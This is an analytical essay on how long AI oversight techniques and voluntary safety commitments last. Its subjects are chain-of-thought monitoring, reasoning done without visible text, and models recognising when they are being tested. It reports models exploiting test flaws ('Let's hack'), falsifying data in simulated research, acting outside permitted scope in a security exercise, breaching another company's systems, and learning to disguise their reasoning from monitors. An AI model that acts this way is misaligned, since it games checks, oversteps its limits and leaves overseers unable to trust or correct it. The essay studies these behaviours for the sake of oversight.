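As with benchmarks, the measured lifespan of chain-of-thought monitoring depends on what counts as the end. The lifespans in the table start in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

| End point | Lifespan by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A developer reports a substantial decline in its leading model | 24 months |
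| Reading the reasoning adds nothing to watching a model's actions | at least 24 months |
| Leading models stop writing readable reasoning | not ended at 27 months |

The second row is a minimum because monitors in OpenAI's standard tests still did substantially better when they could read the reasoning.

Developers who test a technique only on new models can learn that it failed between two tests, but not exactly when. Statisticians call such failure times interval-censored and can account for them, but not for failures that no test catches.

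### What each source of evidence depends on

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, asked what each technique relies on and what could take that away. Their May 2026 paper, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, a literature review, and the researchers' own analysis. It covers five sources of evidence about a model.

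| Source of evidence | What it relies on | What could erode it | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Harmful actions look harmful, and models cannot easily game tests | More complex tasks, and models that recognise tests | Watching actions is a minimum but not enough; gaming of tests is a growing threat |
| Chain of thought | Models reason in readable text | More training, more reasoning without text, new architectures | The most informative source today, under significant pressure |
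| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works | They correspond to concepts people understand | Concepts that drift away from human ones during training | A promising backup, too immature to replace the others |
| Memory | Models store memories and exchange messages in text | Memories stored as numbers, or models that keep learning after release | Changes could undermine oversight |
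| Honesty training | Honesty learned in training carries over to real use | Models that behave honestly only in training | Promising but mostly at an early stage |

Taylor and colleagues found more than twenty ways these sources could degrade, and rated each for likelihood and severity. In Taylor's summary, "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The top severity rating means the problem would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. Many properties in the table face problems rated likely and potentially severe. These ratings are judgements, and there is no record of past failures to check them against.

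The deadline in the definition is a level of AI capability, so the same rating can imply very different lifespans. For example, a 65% probability is the middle of the "likely" range. With a constant hazard, the median time until the problem arrives would then be about 16 months if full automation is two years away, or about four years if full automation is six years away.

Taylor and colleagues are less sure of any one problem than of the overall decline. If five problems each had a 20% chance of occurring and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 67%. If all five depended on a single development, it could be as low as 20%. The case for an overall decline therefore depends on how independent the problems are as well as how many there are.

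UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says existing oversight techniques "largely work well" on today's systems. Taylor's personal verdict is "Not great, not terrible", because people can usually catch models that deliberately do bad things. But Taylor adds that today's conditions may be unusually easy. UK AISI also warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

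### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

Chain-of-thought monitoring works partly because transformers, the design behind nearly all leading language models, have to write out some of their reasoning. A transformer passes each fragment of text through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The model then produces another fragment, which goes back in at the first layer. A calculation that needs more successive steps than one pass allows must therefore go through written text.

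Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this the necessity to think out loud. They distinguish it from propensity, a model's habit of writing down reasoning that it could have done without text. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, though they may not have needed to. Monitors can benefit from such habits, but a change in training could remove them. Necessity should last longer, because it weakens only when models can do more reasoning between one written word and the next.

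Even the reasoning a model needs for a task is not always readable. Models usually write in ordinary language because they first learned from human text, but they could in principle give words private meanings, and they might write down only the harmless part of their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues add that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

They describe several development choices that could end readable reasoning. One is to greatly expand training that rewards only correct answers, since nothing in it rewards clear English. Developers could also reward the reasoning text for being short or inoffensive, which may only make it look better. Training that makes answers more pleasing may unintentionally put a weaker form of this pressure on the reasoning, because the same network writes both.

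The most abrupt change would be a switch to latent reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate results forward as numbers without having to write them down. UK AISI says its experts disagree about whether such designs will become dominant.

Developers know about these risks. Korbak and colleagues include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies prefer designs that need written reasoning, but only "all else equal", so other considerations may override the recommendation. Korbak and colleagues also think that training the reasoning text could sometimes improve safety enough to justify some loss of monitoring. Developers could therefore choose to give up readable reasoning, much as they can choose to drop a safety promise.

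*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how much computation a model's design allows it to do without showing it. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through a readable step. A model with 50 layers that each perform 10 steps in sequence could do about 500 steps before it had to write something. If a redesign let it pass its internal state through the layers 1,000 times before writing, the figure would be about 500,000.

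*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) concludes that a related measure would probably grow slowly as developers scale up standard transformers, but could grow substantially with latent reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds that one new design, a model that refines a passage of text over several rounds, still keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but warns that future latent reasoning models may not.

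### How much models can do without writing

A direct test is to make a model answer immediately, with no written reasoning. In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Gould, Ward and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2019 and 2026 this way, using over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, and calculated time horizons like METR's. GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. The time horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

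The researchers expected the horizon to follow that trend past 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026. Going from 3 minutes to 15 takes 2.3 doublings and going to 40 takes 3.7, so within about five months of GPT-5.5's release, Astra had made gains that would have taken two to four years on the old trend.

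Astra's estimated horizon of 150 minutes is uncertain because Astra had nearly saturated the tests, scoring at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks in the follow-up. When the researchers added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. GPT-5.5's horizon is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from under a minute to about an hour.

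The raw scores are stronger evidence of a large jump. Without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition maths and from 1% to 55% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. UK AISI estimated a horizon of 30 minutes from maths alone. Its independent review also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack.

Gizmodo reports that Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, called the decline a by-product of the models becoming more intelligent. OpenAI does not think a change of architecture explains it, but outsiders cannot easily check this because OpenAI does not publish the models' design. If OpenAI is right, a measure of architecture alone would have given little warning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* notes that its measure does not change with ordinary post-training, which gives a model much of its reasoning ability.

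OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text. Monitoring therefore still seems useful for tasks that are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, though there are now fewer of them. It could already have stopped being useful for ten-minute tasks but remain useful for years on tasks that take a week.

### Tests that models recognise

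In a behavioural test, evaluators put a model in a staged situation and watch what it does. The result applies to real use only if the model would act the same way there. A model that recognises the test may behave better than usual, which makes a good result harder to interpret.

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, but they do not always say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone who counted only disclosures would have wrongly concluded that awareness had fallen by almost four fifths.

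OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with simulated tools and looked for signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test. It found them in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The rate in the original, real work was 0.76%, so a few of these suspicions would probably occur in real work too.

Astra also had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than its predecessor. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion, the reduction was about 57%, so voiced recognition doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though silent recognition still might. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that silent recognition can be far more common than voiced recognition.

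Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, was more cautious. It found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36%, about 200 times the rate. But across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

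Bad test results can also be weaker evidence if the model recognizes that it is being tested. In a simulated security exercise run by UK AISI, Astra sometimes took actions outside the permitted scope while noting that its surroundings might not be real. UK AISI doesn't yet know whether Astra acts this way only when it correctly identifies a simulation. If so, the exercise overstates the danger.

A single test can fail long before behavioural testing as a whole does, because evaluators can replace it with a more realistic one. OpenAI built such tests from real coding tasks. When a judge model compared the simulated runs with the originals, it mistook the simulation for the real run 42.6% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%.

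### Forecasts from age and from design

Readable reasoning in deployed models was 27 months old in December 2026. Gott's rule gives this forecast:

| Forecast | Further life |
|---|---|
| Median | 27 months |
| 50% interval | 9 to 81 months |
| 95% interval | 3 weeks to 88 years |

The starting date is debatable because researchers were already prompting models to reason step by step in 2022. Counting from the end of that year raises both the practice's age and the median to 47 months. September 2024 seems the better choice, because Korbak and colleagues consider the text from prompted models less trustworthy. Developers had trained those models to make all their output look helpful and harmless.

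A more serious problem is that the forecast doesn't reflect anything that happened in 2026 except that readable reasoning survived. On January 1, the rule gave readable reasoning a 39% chance of lasting until the end of 2027. In December it gives 68%. Some increase makes sense because less time remains. But the rule would have given the same 68% if Astra's reasoning had been easier to monitor than its predecessor's. Any forecast based only on how long readable reasoning has lasted, including one from Laplace's rule, has the same problem.

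A conditional forecast starts from the ways monitoring could stop being useful. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens once models can do eight-hour tasks without writing anything, and that their current horizon is 30 minutes. The horizon would then have to double four times to reach the threshold.

| What developers do | Pace | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep current designs, with progress at the long-run rate | One doubling a year | 4 years |
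| Keep current designs, with progress as fast as from GPT-5.5 to Astra | One doubling in about six weeks | 5 to 6 months |
| Switch to latent reasoning | A single jump | Until the first such model replaces current ones |

The second row extrapolates from a single uncertain jump between two models, so it is more a warning than a prediction. The median of 27 months falls between the first two rows but is not evidence for either. In the third row, the age of the practice doesn't matter, because a new architecture could end readable reasoning as easily after 10 years as after 27 months.

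A forecaster who can't tell which of these will happen can combine them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that leading developers switch to latent reasoning by the end of 2027 and, if they don't, a 30% chance that ordinary training makes the text useless for monitoring by then. The chance that the text is still useful is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Both inputs are guesses, and the result is not far from the 68% that Gott's rule gives, but this method lets the forecaster revise the inputs in response to news. If the developers firmly ruled out latent reasoning, the forecast would rise to 70%, and if they adopted it, the forecast would fall close to zero.

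Better measurements could replace some of the guesswork. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes, and to let outsiders verify the figures. It also suggests tracking how fast models' abilities without written reasoning grow relative to their overall ability. Data from prototypes would matter most for forecasting, because it could reveal a switch to latent reasoning before anyone deploys it. Forecasters could use these figures much as cryptographers use the amount of computation that the best known attack on a scheme requires.

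OpenAI has said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that its models' alignment carries over to new situations. It has not said what the limit is. A published number would give forecasters a clear end point and let outsiders see how close each new model came to it.

### Too few endings for a hazard model

There is almost no data for fitting a hazard curve to these techniques. If chain-of-thought monitoring counts as still useful, the record is 27 months of survival with no ending. Under a constant hazard, this rules out a median lifespan below about six months at the 95% level but sets no upper limit. If the decline reported for Astra counts as an ending at 24 months, the 95% interval for the median runs from 4.5 months to 55 years. That interval is nearly as uninformative as the one from Gott's rule, even though calculating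 it requires assuming the shape of the hazard.

Adding other techniques would help less than their number suggests, because the same advances in AI can weaken several at once. Astra was harder to monitor through its reasoning and more likely to say it suspected a test. One technique may also depend on another. Apollo Research (2026) notes that reading the chain of thought is a primary method for detecting whether a model recognises a test. If models stopped writing readable reasoning, evaluators would lose that evidence and much of their ability to notice when behavioural tests had failed.

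If five techniques had lifespans with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, they would provide about as much information on the average lifespan as 1.7 independent ones. Ordinary survival models treat each technique's failure as independent, so they would greatly overstate the precision of their estimates. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and Taylor lists which monitoring methods are likely to fail together among the research questions the field most needs to answer.

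Engineers who have seen few failures often measure wear instead and forecast when it will reach a limit. Something similar may be possible for oversight techniques. OpenAI tests how well models can follow instructions about the form of their reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words. A high score is a bad sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to disguise it. For reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

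Assuming a second increase equal to the first in logits would have predicted 68% for Astra, fairly close to the actual result. The scores therefore provided a warning that could not have come from the technique's age. However, one success with three models is weak evidence for the method, and nobody knows what score would make monitoring useless.

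## How long voluntary safety commitments and AI rules last

A voluntary commitment or rule usually ends because a company or government decides to change it, often in a dated public document. This makes its end easier to find than that of an oversight technique, which can stop working without anyone deciding that it should. But the record is short. The earliest commitments discussed here date from July 2023, and a handful of companies made most of them.

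### How a promise can end

The end of a commitment is easiest to date when a company withdraws it, as Anthropic did when it removed its pause promise after 29 months. A company can also keep a promise but weaken it. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests for dangerous abilities every three months, and the second version, from October 2024, required them every six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of testing well.

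Sometimes a company breaks a promise without changing it, and outsiders may never find out. After the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic reported four lapses, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. One round of tests was three days late. Another lapse was that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for. The second version of the policy dropped the sixfold figure because the science of testing was too immature to support such a precise number. Anthropic may never have kept the promise in that area, which would make its useful life zero, but a list based on the policy's wording would record 13 months.

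Laws can also replace voluntary commitments. The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. If Congress passed such regulations, the commitments would end, but the public might be better protected than before. California already requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They can change the framework if they publish a justification, so a legally binding commitment can still be easy to loosen. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets that law and the EU's code of practice, and said its own framework still went further than the law in places.

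Finally, a promise can end because the company has kept it. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal on October 6, 87 days early, and removed it from its list of goals two weeks later. A data set that counted every deleted promise as broken would misclassify this one.

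### Counting promises instead of documents

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The policy as a whole lasted more than 33 months, but the eight replaced versions had a median life of about six weeks. Someone who relies on a particular promise can't learn from either figure how long it lasted, so the table follows individual promises by Anthropic and OpenAI.

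| Promise | Made | Outcome | Months | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Test models every three months | Sept 2023 | Loosened to six months | 13 | Frequent tests crowded out better ones |
| Stronger safeguards for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own | Sept 2023 | Loosened to extra testing | 13 | Such abilities do not need them at the level first considered |
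| Design tests for the next danger level before building models at the current one | Sept 2023 | Dropped | 18 | Needless complexity |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Sept 2023 | Dropped | 29 | Rivals might carry on |
| Keep an officer responsible for the policy | Sept 2023 | Kept | at least 33 | – |
| Protect dangerous models from theft by sophisticated insiders | Oct 2024 | Dropped | 7 | Few employees could steal a model, so the effect on risk is small |
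| Show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance | Feb 2026 | Loosened to at least 200 employees | 4 | Sensitive material in a growing company |
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| Release no model above "medium" risk | Dec 2023 | Replaced | 16 | Safety will depend more on safeguards in real use |
| Track the risk of mass persuasion | Dec 2023 | Dropped from the framework | 16 | Usage rules can deal with it |

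Four of the five September 2023 promises in the table have been loosened or dropped, and the median life is 18 months. But a changelog lists changes, so it is easy to miss promises that never changed. If the first version contained five more promises that are still unchanged, 60% would have survived and the median would be longer than 33 months. Two of the four endings took effect on the same day in October 2024, so the four came from only three decisions and are weak evidence about promises in general.

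Most of the hazard for a promise in a policy like this one falls on the days when the company revises the document. At least five of Anthropic's eight revisions loosened something, though some revisions also added new duties. The October 2024 version introduced a danger level for AI that can greatly speed up AI research, and the February 2026 version introduced regular public risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, shows the company keeping that promise six months later. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the reports.

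Anthropic changed two of its promises just as they were about to matter. It excluded sophisticated insiders from its stricter security standard on May 14, 2025, and first applied that standard to a model eight days later. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could automate entry-level AI research. It dropped the pause promise two weeks later. This timing doesn't prove that Anthropic made the changes because the promises would soon be harder to keep, and it gives other reasons for both. Still, how close current models are to the level at which a promise starts to bind seems likely to be a better predictor of how long the promise will last than its age.

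A company can also keep acting on a commitment after dropping it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still contained the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Nine months after dropping that commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A forecaster who assumed that Anthropic would no longer pause without the commitment would have been wrong. But Anthropic can now end a pause whenever it likes without breaking its policy, so outsiders have less to rely on.

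### OpenAI's two rewrites

AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates OpenAI's first framework to December 18, 2023. That framework limited the release and further development of models according to their risk. OpenAI replaced it on April 15, 2025, almost 16 months later. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". The new version allowed OpenAI to release more dangerous models if its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

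It is debatable whether this loosened the promise. The first version measured risk after safeguards were in place, so a dangerous model with strong enough safeguards could have counted as medium risk. OpenAI clearly dropped persuasion, one of four areas of risk in the first version, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only the other three. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the update as focusing more sharply on specific risks and strengthening the requirements for reducing them. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a danger level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. It had published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and first revised it in February 2025.

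On August 18, 2026, again about 16 months later, OpenAI announced another rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the two events behind it. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the upcoming Astra model seemed to be reaching the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The two intervals, 484 and 490 days, are almost identical, but probably by coincidence, since the framework's age would not have predicted the Hugging Face breach.

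This time OpenAI made its rules stricter. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had previously focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, and for all tests in which models at or above the level of its Sol model use tools. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. The company also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

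OpenAI changed its practice before it changed its written framework. On September 1, it still used the existing framework to classify Astra as its first Critical model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In late September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence developers should have before they continue a training run, and said a framework to codify them was still in progress. *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards again in November, from training to release. Dating the change by the publication of a new framework would place it months too late.

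OpenAI's first framework provided for a dedicated Preparedness team, and it is disputed whether that commitment has ended. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the team's break-up in July 2026, when the framework was about 31 months old, but that OpenAI says the team still exists. A data set would have to record the commitment as either ended or censored, and either could be wrong.

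### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies have made their promises depend on what competitors do. They reason that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development and the careful one will lose influence. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for dropping the pause promise, although it said the situation had not yet arisen.

The simplest version lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival does. Fortune reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to consider releasing a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind likewise said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on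 whether other developers adopted similar ones.

If a company can drop a safety commitment when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the rivals' hazards add to the company's own. Suppose the company has four rivals, each with a 10% chance per year of releasing such a model. If the rivals act independently, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The commitment could therefore lapse within two years even if the company would otherwise have kept it. The commitment's age would be a poor guide to this risk, which depends on how many rivals are near the frontier and how careful they are.

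Anthropic's current policy reverses the default. The second version kept its safeguards in place unless a rival moved ahead without them. Since February 2026, the duty to delay has applied only in certain situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
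| All rivals with such models can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their safeguards, with delays if needed |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In the first situation, the rivals' progress limits how long a delay can last. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, the promise may require only a three-month pause. In the second, a single careless rival cancels the duty. Anthropic also admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a situation applies. These promises could stay in the policy for years without requiring any action, and anyone who tracked only the text would count them as long-lived.

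One argument for making safety commitments conditional is that a company will eventually drop an unconditional promise it cannot keep, while a conditional one may survive long enough to be used. But a conditional commitment, like an easily amended constitution, may remain in place after it has stopped offering the protection it once did.

### Whether companies do what they promised

The oldest commitments were more than 40 months old in December 2026 and had never been formally withdrawn. In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed with the White House on eight commitments, including outside testing, public reporting and protection of their models from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

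Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how far the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024, and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own documents showed it had met. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

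Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, so companies may have lost points for things they did but didn't disclose. A score of 53% therefore doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. Security is the clearest example, since publishing too much about how a company guards its models could help thieves. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, and the other five met at most two of its three indicators, so the average cannot be higher than 20.8%. The paper gives two averages for it, 17% and 22.9%, and only 17% fits these results.

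The wording also made compliance hard to judge. For example, the commitments ask companies to "empower" their trust and safety teams without saying what that involves. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions. About half the answers were positive, so they would have agreed on roughly 50% by chance, which puts their agreement about halfway between chance and perfect. Without agreement on whether a company is keeping a promise, researchers can't date when it stops.

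The study scored companies only once, so it does not measure how long commitments last. Every company met the indicator on reporting what its models can do, which also helps advertise them, but none met the one on helping citizens understand AI. This suggests that promises last longer when companies would benefit from keeping them anyway, but confirming it would require scoring the same indicators every year.

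The commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024 are easier to check because one of them had a deadline. Sixteen companies initially promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Any company that missed the deadline broke that promise after nine months. Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with such frameworks in 2026, including Anthropic. Even if all twelve were among the original sixteen signatories, four of them would still have published nothing about a year after the deadline. The count would include even a weak framework or one that the company ignores.

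A newer set of promises is too young for any of these tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that on September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says its terms amount to telling companies to police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering making the accord binding, which would replace the promise with law. Under Gott's rule, the accord had an even chance, as of December 5, of ending by February 10, 2027. That forecast is probably too pessimistic, like the one for the three-week-old iPhone.

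Outside auditors could make the next compliance study easier. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, as it promised earlier in the autumn. These evaluators might notice a broken promise long before it showed up in public documents.

### The order that ended on a known date

Executive Order 14110 is the best case for comparing forecasts based on age with forecasts based on other evidence, because forecasters could see what would most likely end it more than a year in advance. President Biden signed it on October 30, 2023. It required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In December 2023, Donald Trump promised to cancel it on his first day if he won the presidency, and the Republican platform of July 2024 also promised to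 repeal it. The election was on November 5, 2024, and the winner would take office on January 20, 2025.

On its first anniversary, six days before the election, the order had an even chance of lasting another year under Gott's rule. A forecaster could instead have started from the election and assumed that Trump had an even chance of winning. If he won, the forecaster might have put the chance that he would cancel the order at 90% on his first day and 95% by the following October. If Kamala Harris won, the forecaster might have given the order a 5% chance of ending each year. These are guesses, but reasonable ones given how close the polls were.

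| Event | Gott's rule, October 30 | Election model, October 30 | Gott's rule, November 6 | Election model, November 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends by January 20, 2025 | 18% | 45% | 17% | 90% |
| Ends by October 30, 2025 | 50% | 50% | 49% | 95% |
| Still in force on January 20, 2029 | 19% | about 40% | 20% | under 5% |

Before the election, the two methods gave the order the same chance of lasting another year, but their forecasts differed in almost every other way. The election model gave a higher probability than the other method both that the order would end within three months and that it would last more than four years, because the order's future depended on one election. The median was nearly useless because a small change in the odds of a Trump win would have moved it by years.

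After the vote, the election model's estimated chance that the order would end by inauguration day doubled to 90%, while the estimate from Gott's rule fell slightly because the order was a week older. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, when it was 448 days old. A hazard model based on past executive orders could have done better than Gott's rule if it included a change of party, but it would still have needed the election result to move from roughly even odds to near certainty.

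The order had the force of law but lasted less than 15 months. Its repeal did not undo everything done under it. By the order's first anniversary, the Biden White House reported that agencies had completed more than a hundred tasks, including published reports and guidelines. Wang and colleagues note that the companies' voluntary commitments of 2023 also survived, and these are formally still in place although they have no legal force.

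### Compute thresholds that outlive their purpose

The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations can stop working without being repealed, because it stays fixed while models grow. It applies to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is easy to measure and correlates with what the model can do. The EU AI Act sets a lower fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties.

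Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold. They assumed that the total computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year, allotted 30–40% of it to training released models, and divided that among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. These are their median forecasts:

| Training operations | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
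|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ | 23 | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ | 0 | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Above 10²⁷ | 0 | 2 | 27 | 9–56 |

All the observed counts for 2020 to 2023 fell within the model's 90% ranges, but this was a weak test because Kumar and Manning built it with data from those years. Its estimate for the end of 2024 is better evidence, since it put 23 AI models above 10²⁵ and a separate count found 24. By April 2025, about 30 released models were above 10²⁵ and two were above 10²⁶. Executive Order 14110 therefore probably ended before any released model had crossed its threshold.

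The table also shows that multiplying the threshold by ten would give regulators only about two years before the same number of models exceeded it. About 23 models were above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024, a similar number should be above 10²⁶ at the end of 2026, and slightly more should be above 10²⁷ at the end of 2028.

A compute threshold that many models exceed may still be useful, depending on its purpose. If the EU's threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models, it was out of date before the EU's duties for models above it began in August 2025. By that April, the largest models had used more than ten times the threshold amount of compute. If the threshold is meant to catch any model above a fixed level of danger, it may still work, and the growing number of models above it only means that there are more dangerous models. Regulators would then need more staff, since the median forecast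 is that 22 models will cross the threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028.

Better training methods create the opposite problem, because they let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. If the amount needed fell by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. The rule would no longer cover it, even though it was just as dangerous. Both problems get worse with time, so a fixed threshold has a rising hazard, the reverse of the Lindy effect.

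Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. It would cover 14 to 16 new models every year. That is easier to administer, but a model that was dangerous in 2025 could drop out of scope by 2027 just because larger ones had appeared. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, so the rule can last if the Commission keeps updating it.

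The EU has also been changing when its rules take effect. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. In November 2025, it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not postpone the duties tied to the 10²⁵ threshold. A lifespan study should measure a rule's useful life from the date it takes effect, because counting from the date lawmakers passed it would include years when the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

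The Biden administration used the American threshold of 10²⁶ again in a January 2025 export rule. That May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. California then put the same number into its 2025 law on frontier AI. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* describes a federal proposal to override state AI laws, which could include California's, but the proposal had not been enacted when AGORA collected it in July. The frontier AI bills that members of Congress put forward in late 2026 are not law either. Whether California's threshold survives therefore depends much more on what Congress does than on how long the threshold has been in force.

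## Scoring age-only estimates against hazard models, and setting review dates

Gott's rule did badly on Executive Order 14110, but one case can't show which forecasting method is better. A fair comparison needs forecasts made at fixed ages and a score that doesn't reward vague forecasts.

### Scoring a lifespan forecast

Good calibration isn't evidence for Gott's rule, because the rule is calibrated whatever the lifespans are, as long as forecasts are made at random moments in them. A better method can only match it on this test.

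Suppose some tools have a constant hazard and an average life of 20 months, and two forecasters come across them at random moments. One uses Gott's rule and the other knows the hazard. Both are perfectly calibrated. The 95% interval for a tool's remaining life runs from 15 days to 74 months for the forecaster who knows the hazard, a ratio of 146 between the upper and lower ends. Under Gott's rule, that ratio is 1,521.

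The simplest score for a single-number forecast is the absolute error, the gap in months between the forecast and the outcome. This gap is unknown for cases that haven't ended (censored cases), and leaving them out favours methods that predict short lives. *Stop Chasing the C-index when Evaluating Survival Analysis Models* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2026) adds that absolute error tests only the predicted median, not the rest of the distribution. Its review of 92 papers found that about 72% used scores that didn't match their aims or didn't handle censoring properly. The most popular score, the C-index, measures only how well a model orders cases, so doubling every forecast would leave it unchanged.

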